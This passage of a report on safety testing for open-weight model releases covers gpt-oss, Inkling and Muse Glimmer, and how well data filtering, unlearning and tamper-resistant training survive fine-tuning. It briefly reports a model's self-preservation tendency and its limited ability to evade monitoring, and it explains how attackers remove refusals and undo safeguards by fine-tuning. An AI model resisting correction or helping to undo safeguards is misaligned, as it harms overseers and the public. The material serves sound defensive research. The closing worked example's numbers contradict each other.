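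OpenAI also wanted to estimate the release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it would add beyond that of models people could already download. It compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with Perplexity's Deep Research, a hosted service that appears to combine DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

### Results in biology

The first four tests in the table are OpenAI's internal ones. The last row averages four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

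| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
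| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose mistakes in procedures that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's tests | Apply knowledge of virology, molecular biology and pathogens | About level | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

Even after the researchers added training data on faulty procedures, the model fell short of the 54% target on ProtocolQA, the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile. The researchers also took the most common answer to each question from many copies of the model, but this did not help.

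On most of the internal tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the published gpt-oss without browsing. SecureBio's tests don't cover Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio finished its analysis.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's improvement in biology to removing its refusals and giving it a browsing tool. Someone with an uncensored copy and an ordinary search tool might get much of the benefit without a seven-figure budget. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI also trained its model to browse well.

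### Results in hacking

The researchers trained gpt-oss for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a deliberate flaw to find a hidden piece of text. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3.

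The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

The changes that helped in biology had little effect on hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in the tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Although the researchers had trained the model with a browser, 74% of the time it didn't try to browse, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for agentic work, which may explain why further training on hacking puzzles added so little.

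The researchers tried other methods, including training on successful attempts by a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None raised the score by more than four percentage points. They then estimated how far an attacker could get simply by trying again, using the formula

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for repeated attempts that fail for the same reason. With α at 1, the attempts are independent. With α at 0.5, 400 attempts are worth only 20 independent ones. Fitting the formula to the model's results, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

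An attacker looking for flaws in public source code can make hundreds of failed attempts on their own machine without anyone noticing. On a live network, that many failures would be much more likely to alert the defenders.

### How far the results support the release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or hacking. If o3 is below High and the fine-tuned model is no more capable than o3, then it is below High too.

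The evidence that gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold is fairly strong for hacking, at least for the methods OpenAI tried. In biology the margin was thin. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than o3 on one internal test and level with it on SecureBio's. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the High threshold, since it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology. The biology results therefore suggest that gpt-oss was only just below the threshold.

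The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 on a biology test and unmodified DeepSeek R1 scores 56. Releasing gpt-oss appears to give attackers four more points. But if the same fine-tuning would raise DeepSeek R1 to 59, they gain only one, because they could have fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 instead. Leaving the other models unmodified probably inflates the estimate of marginal risk, which makes OpenAI's conclusion that the risk was small more convincing.

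But a model that only matches the best available test score can still add risk if it is easier to run, because more people can then use that level of capability. Even the larger gpt-oss model needs much less hardware than DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of fine-tuning and use could affect a model's marginal risk, but they looked only at test scores.

Some of the differences are also small enough that they could be partly due to chance. SecureBio's virology test had 101 questions in this study, so a score of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Averaging four tests reduces the noise, but a lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 is still modest.

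More fundamentally, most of these tests are harmless substitutes for the task that matters. Guerra explains that information is only one small step towards a biological attack, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. The whole process is very hard to test. A high score on questions about laboratory work may therefore exaggerate how much help a model gives, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests for novices. The tests may also miss other ways the model helps, so a low score is not completely reassuring.

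OpenAI may also have underestimated what the model could do. Its training data was small and contained no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and its models had only basic tools. Further pre-training might have restored some of the biology knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The hacking result is especially uncertain because Z.ai made large gains from further post-training between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, though on a much larger model. The study did not measure what attackers could do with gpt-oss using the tools and training data of 2026.

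o3 has also become less useful as a reference. If OpenAI was right that o3 was below High, the arrival of better closed models doesn't change that. But a developer can't use the comparison to clear an open model that is stronger than o3, and such models are now common. Even the small Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B came within about two points of o3 on the ECI. In hacking, every model in OpenAI's 2025 study failed the simulated networks without hints, while a year later Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's.

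Comparing an open model with the best closed model of the day, instead of with o3, would be a much weaker test. Closed models have far surpassed o3, and some are dangerous enough that their developers offer them only with safeguards. An open model could trail one of these by a year and still have High capability.

### METR's review of the method

Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked METR to review its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, a small closed OpenAI model. It then questioned the researchers. METR did not run the experiments, assess gpt-oss as a whole, or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

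OpenAI restricted the review to recommendations that proposed additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, addressed catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. OpenAI's definition of the attacker also excluded better-resourced groups. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could develop further.

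METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that passed it might therefore have reached High. The review led to some substantial changes:

- OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models.
- It added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA.
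- It published results for a model that had only been trained not to refuse, which helps to separate unwillingness from lack of ability.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed skills and budget, and showed how extra computing power at the time of use affected one of the tests.

These changes made the simulated attack stronger and its results easier to interpret. OpenAI did less about the remaining urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. It replied that it weighs test results, likely threats and safeguards in a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how much more capable gpt-oss would have had to be for OpenAI to rate it High.

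OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while the table in METR's review adds up to eight. The difference may come from the recommendation about criteria, which METR counts as only partially addressed. METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but that it removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.

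### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling (975 billion parameters) on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small (276 billion) on 30 July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. To test abilities related to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company used versions of the models with their refusals suppressed.

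Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users, Far.ai tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Their tests covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study, and they worked with the model itself, whereas METR reviewed only a method. However, only Far.ai provided an outside check on weapons and hacking.

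Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company thinks it is important that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities available, but does not consider this sufficient. It also asked whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling can handle images and audio, or because it is easy to customise and obtain. OpenAI's study left out factors like these.

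The conclusion is harder to check than OpenAI's. The Inkling card and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) give dozens of scores for programming, reasoning and refusals, but none for the versions without refusals. Readers can't tell whether Inkling was far below the most dangerous open model or almost equal to it.

The standard had also shifted since 2025. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with models such as DeepSeek R1, but by July 2026 people could download much stronger ones such as GLM-5.2. A new model could therefore be considerably more dangerous than one released a year earlier and still be "no more dangerous than what is already available". Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually reach High, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

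### Inferring Muse Glimmer's risk from Muse Spark

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework did not require a full assessment of Muse Glimmer, because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway as a precaution and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three areas it tracks. Meta inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control, because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same ratings. It tested chemistry and biology directly.

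An inference of this kind is valid if

worst case of the smaller model ≤ worst case of the larger model < danger threshold

where the worst case includes whatever an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning. OpenAI relied on it for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss-120b and found it below High, so it was reasonable to assume that its weaker sibling was below High as well.

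The inference fails if the larger model is over the threshold and is acceptable only because of its safeguards. Suppose the threshold is 70 and a flagship scores 85. Its developer can still offer it behind service-level safeguards. A smaller model that scores 78 is weaker but still over the threshold, and it has no such safeguards after release.

According to the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology before adding safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe if deployed without them. The lower rating after safeguards does not show how risky Muse Glimmer is, so Meta needed to test that model separately. The table combines scores from Meta's two documents.

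| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| Dual-use biology (WMDP) | 88.4% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| Dual-use chemistry (WMDP) | 85.6% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| Errors in procedures (ProtocolQA) | 87.3% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% |

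Muse Glimmer scores lower than Muse Spark on every test, but by only two to three points on two of them. On ProtocolQA it comes within two points of Kimi K3, which has almost 100 times as many parameters. Meta considers the dual-use tests largely saturated, meaning the best models all score so highly that the tests hardly distinguish them.

Meta reasons that Muse Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones, and is therefore unlikely to enable new threats. This argument is about marginal risk, so it doesn't establish that the model is below "high risk", which Meta defines by what a model could contribute to a catastrophe, regardless of what else people can download. To establish that, Meta relies on separate tests of the obstacles that would stop a real attacker. Muse Glimmer again came out as "moderate or lower", but the model card gives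 no scores for these tests. Muse Spark's scores had ranged from 50% on biological threats to 92% on carrying out an operation.

The inference about hacking is better supported. Meta based Muse Spark 1.0's rating mainly on lack of ability, although it also cited the model's refusals and its own monitoring. Muse Spark 1.0 solved 65.4% of the Cybench challenges, compared with the 93.0% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of the longer scenarios in a test by Irregular, although Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it had solid basic knowledge of the field. A model that is clearly worse at hacking than Muse Spark 1.0 would probably be below Meta's threshold too.

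But Meta's evidence leaves out fine-tuning. Meta says in its Muse Spark report that it did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights. That assumption made sense for Muse Spark, which Meta was offering only through its own services, but not for Muse Glimmer, whose model card describes no fine-tuning test either. Suppose the danger threshold is 70, Muse Spark scores 60, and Muse Glimmer scores 45. An attacker would then have to add 25 points to make Muse Glimmer dangerous. OpenAI's small gains with gpt-oss suggest that this would be difficult, but Z.ai's large gains show that it is not always difficult.

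A "broadly weaker" model can also be better at some tasks. Inkling-Small scores one point below Inkling on the Artificial Analysis index but beats it on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, 80.2% to 77.6%. It is much worse at recalling facts, scoring 20.6% on SimpleQA Verified against Inkling's 43.9%. A smaller model can therefore equal or beat a larger one at programming, the skill most closely linked to hacking. Meta could have checked whether this was true of Muse Glimmer by running the hacking tests it had already used for Muse Spark, but the card includes no such results.

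A less capable model is not necessarily better behaved, so the inference about loss of control has to rest on ability. Meta found that Muse Spark 1.0 showed some tendency towards self-preservation in controlled tests, but thought it lacked the skills to evade monitoring or do sustained work on its own. Muse Glimmer presumably lacks those skills too.

Muse Glimmer's hacking rating depends on Meta's choice of Muse Spark 1.0 as the reference. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* says the company could not rule out "high risk" for the next version without safeguards, in hacking as well as in chemistry and biology. If Meta had compared Muse Glimmer with version 1.1, finding it weaker would not have settled the rating.

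Meta can't use the argument for Muse Spark Open either, because that model is based on version 1.2, which is presumably at least as capable as 1.1. Refusal tests can show whether Muse Spark Open's extra safety training works in the model as published, but Meta would have to try to remove that training by altering the weights to find out how long it holds up.

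## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up best among the protections that researchers have tried to build into open weights. In one experiment it withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, while outside testers have needed only several hundred steps to undo protections added after training. Filtering seems to reduce general ability only slightly when the subject is biology, but it would probably do much more harm when the subject is hacking, because repairing software also requires knowing how it breaks.

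A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. Researchers count steps to measure how much a safeguard delays someone trying to remove it. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in the weights, so a developer can only try to make removal laborious.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to misuse. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. To misuse a filtered model, an attacker has to teach it the subject, which is harder than removing its refusals.

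The filter has two stages. The first is a simple text search for suspicious terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A document that contains at least two of the terms goes to a small classifier, which labels it as concerning either threats or ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents needed only the text search, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

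The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Much of the removed text was harmless science. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

The researchers tested the filtered models on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. In this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests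 of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. They also still lacked the filtered biology knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, whereas the protections added after training soon stopped working. Filtering should therefore also prevent a company from accidentally weakening the safeguard when it fine-tunes a model for another purpose.

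Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is still cheap. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost around $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real bottleneck, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their experiment gave the simulated attacker such a dataset, so it was a demanding test of the safeguards in this respect. But once one group assembles and shares a suitable dataset, other attackers can use it, and nobody has established how much effort it would take to make a truly dangerous one.

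The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and they didn't turn any of the models into chatbots or agents. The results show that filtering can work, but not how well it would work in a model people would choose over Qwen or Gemma.

### When someone supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would struggle to answer from memory but could easily answer with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they received the summary along with the question. Giving such a model a search tool or a folder of papers therefore restores some of what filtering removed.

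Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. Models trained this way failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answers. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also made the models more resistant to some other attacks. But circuit breaking wears off under fine-tuning, and none of the models, even those with both protections, resisted an attack that fine-tuned them and then asked questions with the answers in the prompt.

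How serious this is depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers little extra help if a person can easily find the information without it. However, a model can read a thousand papers in the time a novice needs for one, though it may choose them badly, because searching well takes some knowledge of the subject. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, and no safeguard against supplied text that also survives tampering.

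The same weakness reduces the cost to legitimate users. A virologist whose model lacks some specialised knowledge can supply the relevant papers.

### Why filtering seemed to do nothing for gpt-oss

OpenAI had a much less encouraging result when it tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology. It cut the text from several biology datasets in the model's training data by about half, and reused a filter for weapons-related material built for GPT-4o. To test whether the cut had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scores about the same on general tests but was trained without the same cut. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that both models would answer. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

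| | *Deep Ignorance* models | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | Removed every flagged document, in the strictest version | Halved several biology datasets and applied an existing weapons filter |
| Size | 6.9 billion parameters | 117 billion parameters |
| Comparison | The same model trained on unfiltered data | A different model with similar general scores |
| Effect on biology | Near chance on the harder version of the test | None visible |

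The most likely explanation is that removing half the data is too little. If five training documents mention a fact and a developer drops half of all documents at random, an average of 2.5 mentions remain, and the chance of losing all five is about 3%. A filter that catches 95% of documents mentioning the fact leaves an average of 0.25 and removes all five about 77% of the time. Halving the data makes most facts appear less often, but a large model may need only a few mentions to learn them. Other datasets that OpenAI didn't reduce may also have contained the same facts.

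The comparison probably also doesn't measure the effect of the weapons filter. OpenAI had already built that filter for GPT-4o, so it may well have used it for o4-mini too. If so, gpt-oss and o4-mini would have benefited equally, and the gpt-oss result would be evidence only about the halving.

A third difference is that O'Brien and colleagues changed only the training data, so the data must explain the difference in scores. OpenAI's two models differ in many ways, and gpt-oss could have lost some biology knowledge through the reduction and gained as much from something else. The tests also differ, since WMDP mostly measures recall, while some of OpenAI's biology tests require a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which it may be able to do partly by reasoning.

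Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that the method became more effective as models grew. It measured effectiveness by how much computing a model trained on filtered data would need to match one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering tokens could also keep much of the harmless science that document filters remove.

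OpenAI found its result reassuring in one respect, because if using half the biology data made no difference, an attacker who restores the other half may not gain much biology ability either. This doesn't make gpt-oss any safer than an unfiltered model.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering has worked better for scientific knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. One suggested reason is that a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

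O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies such as insulting people or complying with a bad request, which require no precise knowledge. A model that has never read an insult can probably still compose one from ordinary words, but it can't work out the result of an experiment it has never read about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked less well on niche scientific topics, perhaps because a model can fill a small gap from the surrounding literature.

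Teaching a model false information has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote their biology documents to contain errors and added them to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to retrain. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts familiarised the models with the subject enough to improve their guesses.

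### Training a finished model to resist tampering

A developer can't filter the data of a model it has already trained, and retraining a large model costs millions of dollars. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect the finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method. TAR first disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous text so that the model can't answer questions about that material. It then adjusts the weights so that an attacker who fine-tunes the model makes as little progress as possible. The attacker would have to train for longer or find an approach that the developer hadn't prepared for.

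The TAR paper's abstract claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and its tests covered 28 simulated attackers and up to 5,000 steps. A similar method, RepNoise, appeared just as strong. A model protected by RepNoise still refused more than 90% of the harmful questions in a test after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests on the models that both teams had published. They mostly used attacks that the teams claimed their safeguards could resist, but got drastically different results. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test five times, the protection sometimes failed. Other small changes, such as different fine-tuning software or a reworded test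 prompt, also overturned claims about one method or the other.

Since an attacker can keep trying, one failed attack is weak evidence that a model is secure. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with physical safes, where a TL-15 rating means only that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They want developers to describe their safeguards just as narrowly. They accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make some attacks harder.

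These methods can also damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier testers had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues report that, across the field, methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to sacrifice a good deal of the model's general knowledge. That loss would make a barely competitive open model uncompetitive.

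More recent tests have produced similar results. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lists fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and retests six. It finds that their protection weakens as training continues, which is consistent with what Hossain and colleagues found for hardened models. Casper and colleagues report that developers of such defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps.

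The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the developers themselves, and Casper was a lead author of both that study and the review that praises it. The comparison with other protections is still informative, because the same team tested them all. But outside testers might well find a lower figure, as they did for TAR. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so anyone can run their own tests.

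### Making a tampered model unreliable

*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the resulting model useless for harm. The model is supposed to answer dangerous requests with instructions that look convincing but contain a flaw that makes them fail. The study applied this method to eight models, including small ones of the kind developers publish alongside a flagship, and seven met its targets for effectiveness and ordinary usefulness.

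After the attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers contained a fatal flaw, an increase of 27 to 84 percentage points over the same models without the defence. On questions held out from the rest of the study, the defence's benefit was 75.5 points for a Gemma 4 model but only 13.5 for gpt-oss-20b.

An attacker can ask the same question many times, and the study does not claim that its method resists this. If 70% of answers contain a fatal flaw and the flaws are independent, at least one of ten answers will be free of fatal flaws about 97% of the time. The attacker still has to recognise that answer. An expert might, but a novice may have no way to tell, and novices are the people developers worry most about helping with biology. The method could also harm people who remove refusals for legitimate reasons, if the false answers spread beyond the intended subjects.

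### Unlearning before distillation

Unlearning is further training that suppresses something a model already knows. Ordinary unlearning takes little compute, but brief fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that the suppression withstands much more fine-tuning if a developer distils the model into a new one after unlearning.

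Their first experiment shows why. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, treating Korean as the ability to remove, and a second model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it far faster, so some of its Korean must have survived in the weights without affecting its outputs. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Distillation passes on only what a teacher's outputs reveal, so it does not transfer Korean hidden in the weights.

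In practice, a developer has no model that never learned the dangerous subject, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to make the teacher. The new students still relearned the missing ability much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some tests they were almost as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Their resistance depended on the quality of the unlearning. In a test that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, one method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted skills and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant.

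Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They set the damaged weights with the formula

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

where α determines how much of the old model to erase and β scales the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 only random weights remain. More damage gave more resistance but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

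If the same ratio applied to gpt-oss-120b, the repair would cost roughly $2.5 million to $3.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which is a lot to spend on one safeguard. But a company already distilling a smaller model from its flagship has to pay most of this anyway. The extra cost is mainly the unlearning, which takes far less computing than training the student.

Meta, for example, could have suppressed dangerous biology in a copy of Muse Spark and used that copy to train Muse Glimmer. Customers would still have had the original Muse Spark, with its knowledge intact, behind Meta's service-level safeguards. Removing dangerous documents from the student's training data might not be enough to keep that knowledge out of a distilled model, because an unmodified teacher's probabilities reflect everything it has learned, and some of that could pass to the student through related texts.

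The developer would have to use the altered teacher throughout training. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on its teacher's outputs in more than one phase, and switching back to the original Muse Spark for a later phase could restore what the earlier phase had left out. Mixing in ordinary next-token training would cause a similar problem, because the student would learn directly from any dangerous documents still in the data.

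Lee and colleagues also tested the method on a more realistic model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the WMDP questions. It again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods had a similar trade-off between safety and ability. The researchers attribute the loss to too little distillation, as they used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. A large developer could use far more and would probably lose less. But nobody seems to have published a test on a model of Muse Glimmer's size, and in these experiments the student was as large as its teacher.

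### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Thinking Machines Lab suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as which conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these from particular documents, so a developer may be able to leave those documents out of the training data without affecting ordinary use. The company considers this an open question, because a capable model might work out some of the missing facts by reasoning, and the boundary between dangerous and ordinary science is often unclear.

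Hacking has no such separate body of documents. A report that explains how to fix a memory error usually also explains what triggers it. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning about vulnerabilities would have to remove many bug reports, security fixes and discussions of how programs fail, which are also the texts that programming assistants learn from. In CAISI's tests, models that were better at programming were also better at building exploits. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence among the unsolved problems of filtering.

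Removing knowledge of virology therefore has a much lower commercial cost than weakening programming ability, because few people choose a 30-billion-parameter model for virology and many choose one for programming. Muse Glimmer already trails Qwen3.6 27B on command-line work. If Meta weakened it further to make it safer, users could download Qwen instead, and Meta would lose part of its market without keeping the ability from attackers.

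Filtering documents also can't prevent a model from learning to build exploits through reinforcement learning. A developer can leave exploit-building tasks out of its own training, which should reduce programming ability less than filtering would, but a well-funded attacker could train the model on them later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a released model can remain useful and still be unable to acquire a particular ability from new data. Most earlier defences instead try to preserve refusals or other safe behaviour.

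Lee and colleagues made a model slower to relearn the hacking part of WMDP. But that part consists of multiple-choice questions about security, and a model that scores low on them might still be able to find a flaw in a program or write code to exploit it. They used MMLU to measure what the model kept, and MMLU is not a programming test, so the result doesn't show how much coding ability a model would lose through unlearning.

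### Problems without a tested solution

Filtering could have other weaknesses even if it works well on English biology texts. Casper and colleagues point out that training data comes in many languages and increasingly includes images, and a filter can miss material in one language or format that it would catch in another. Mistakes are also expensive to correct, because the developer may not find out that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

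Researchers don't know whether a model can piece together a dangerous ability from documents that are each harmless. Removing one subject could affect others in unexpected ways that a few general benchmarks might not reveal. Most tests of tamper resistance use fine-tuning alone, although merging, pruning and compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safeguards built into open models as promising but still at an early stage.

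A developer could avoid the problem by keeping some of the model's layers on its own servers and letting users run the rest, but every token would have to travel back and forth, which slows the model down. Attackers can also easily reconstruct a small hidden part, at least in the small models that researchers have tested, and it isn't clear how much of a large model the developer would need to hide. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only on inputs the developer has approved, but this is further from practical use. Casper and colleagues say current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion.

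## Rules and conditions for releasing weights

No safeguard in the weights reliably survives fine-tuning, so a developer's strongest control over an open model is the decision whether to publish it. The developer usually makes that decision alone. European and American laws base developers' duties on how much computing went into a model, and most smaller open models appear to fall below the thresholds. Developers' own rules differ mainly in whether they judge a release by the danger it adds or by how dangerous the model itself is. In December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, adopted a policy that uses both tests and under which it may keep its strongest models closed.

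### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that most research on misuse did not make the comparison. For example, a model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already have good templates and spam filters catch both kinds of email equally well. Absolute risk is the danger the model poses regardless of the alternatives.

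The marginal test excludes harm that would have happened without the release. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scoring 70 or more on a danger scale could give a novice serious help with an attack, and that the highest score among downloadable models is 55. Five developers publish models in turn, each following the rule that a release may score at most four points above the highest score already available. The fifth model could score 75.

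| Release | Danger score | Increase over the best available model | Increase over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 62 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 65 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 69 | 4 | 14 |
| E | 72 | 3 | 17 |

Every release follows the rule, yet the last one, release D, crosses the danger line. Its developer can truthfully claim to have added only three points. A limit of ten points above the original model would have blocked release D, but someone would have to choose the original model and keep the limit in place as other models improved.

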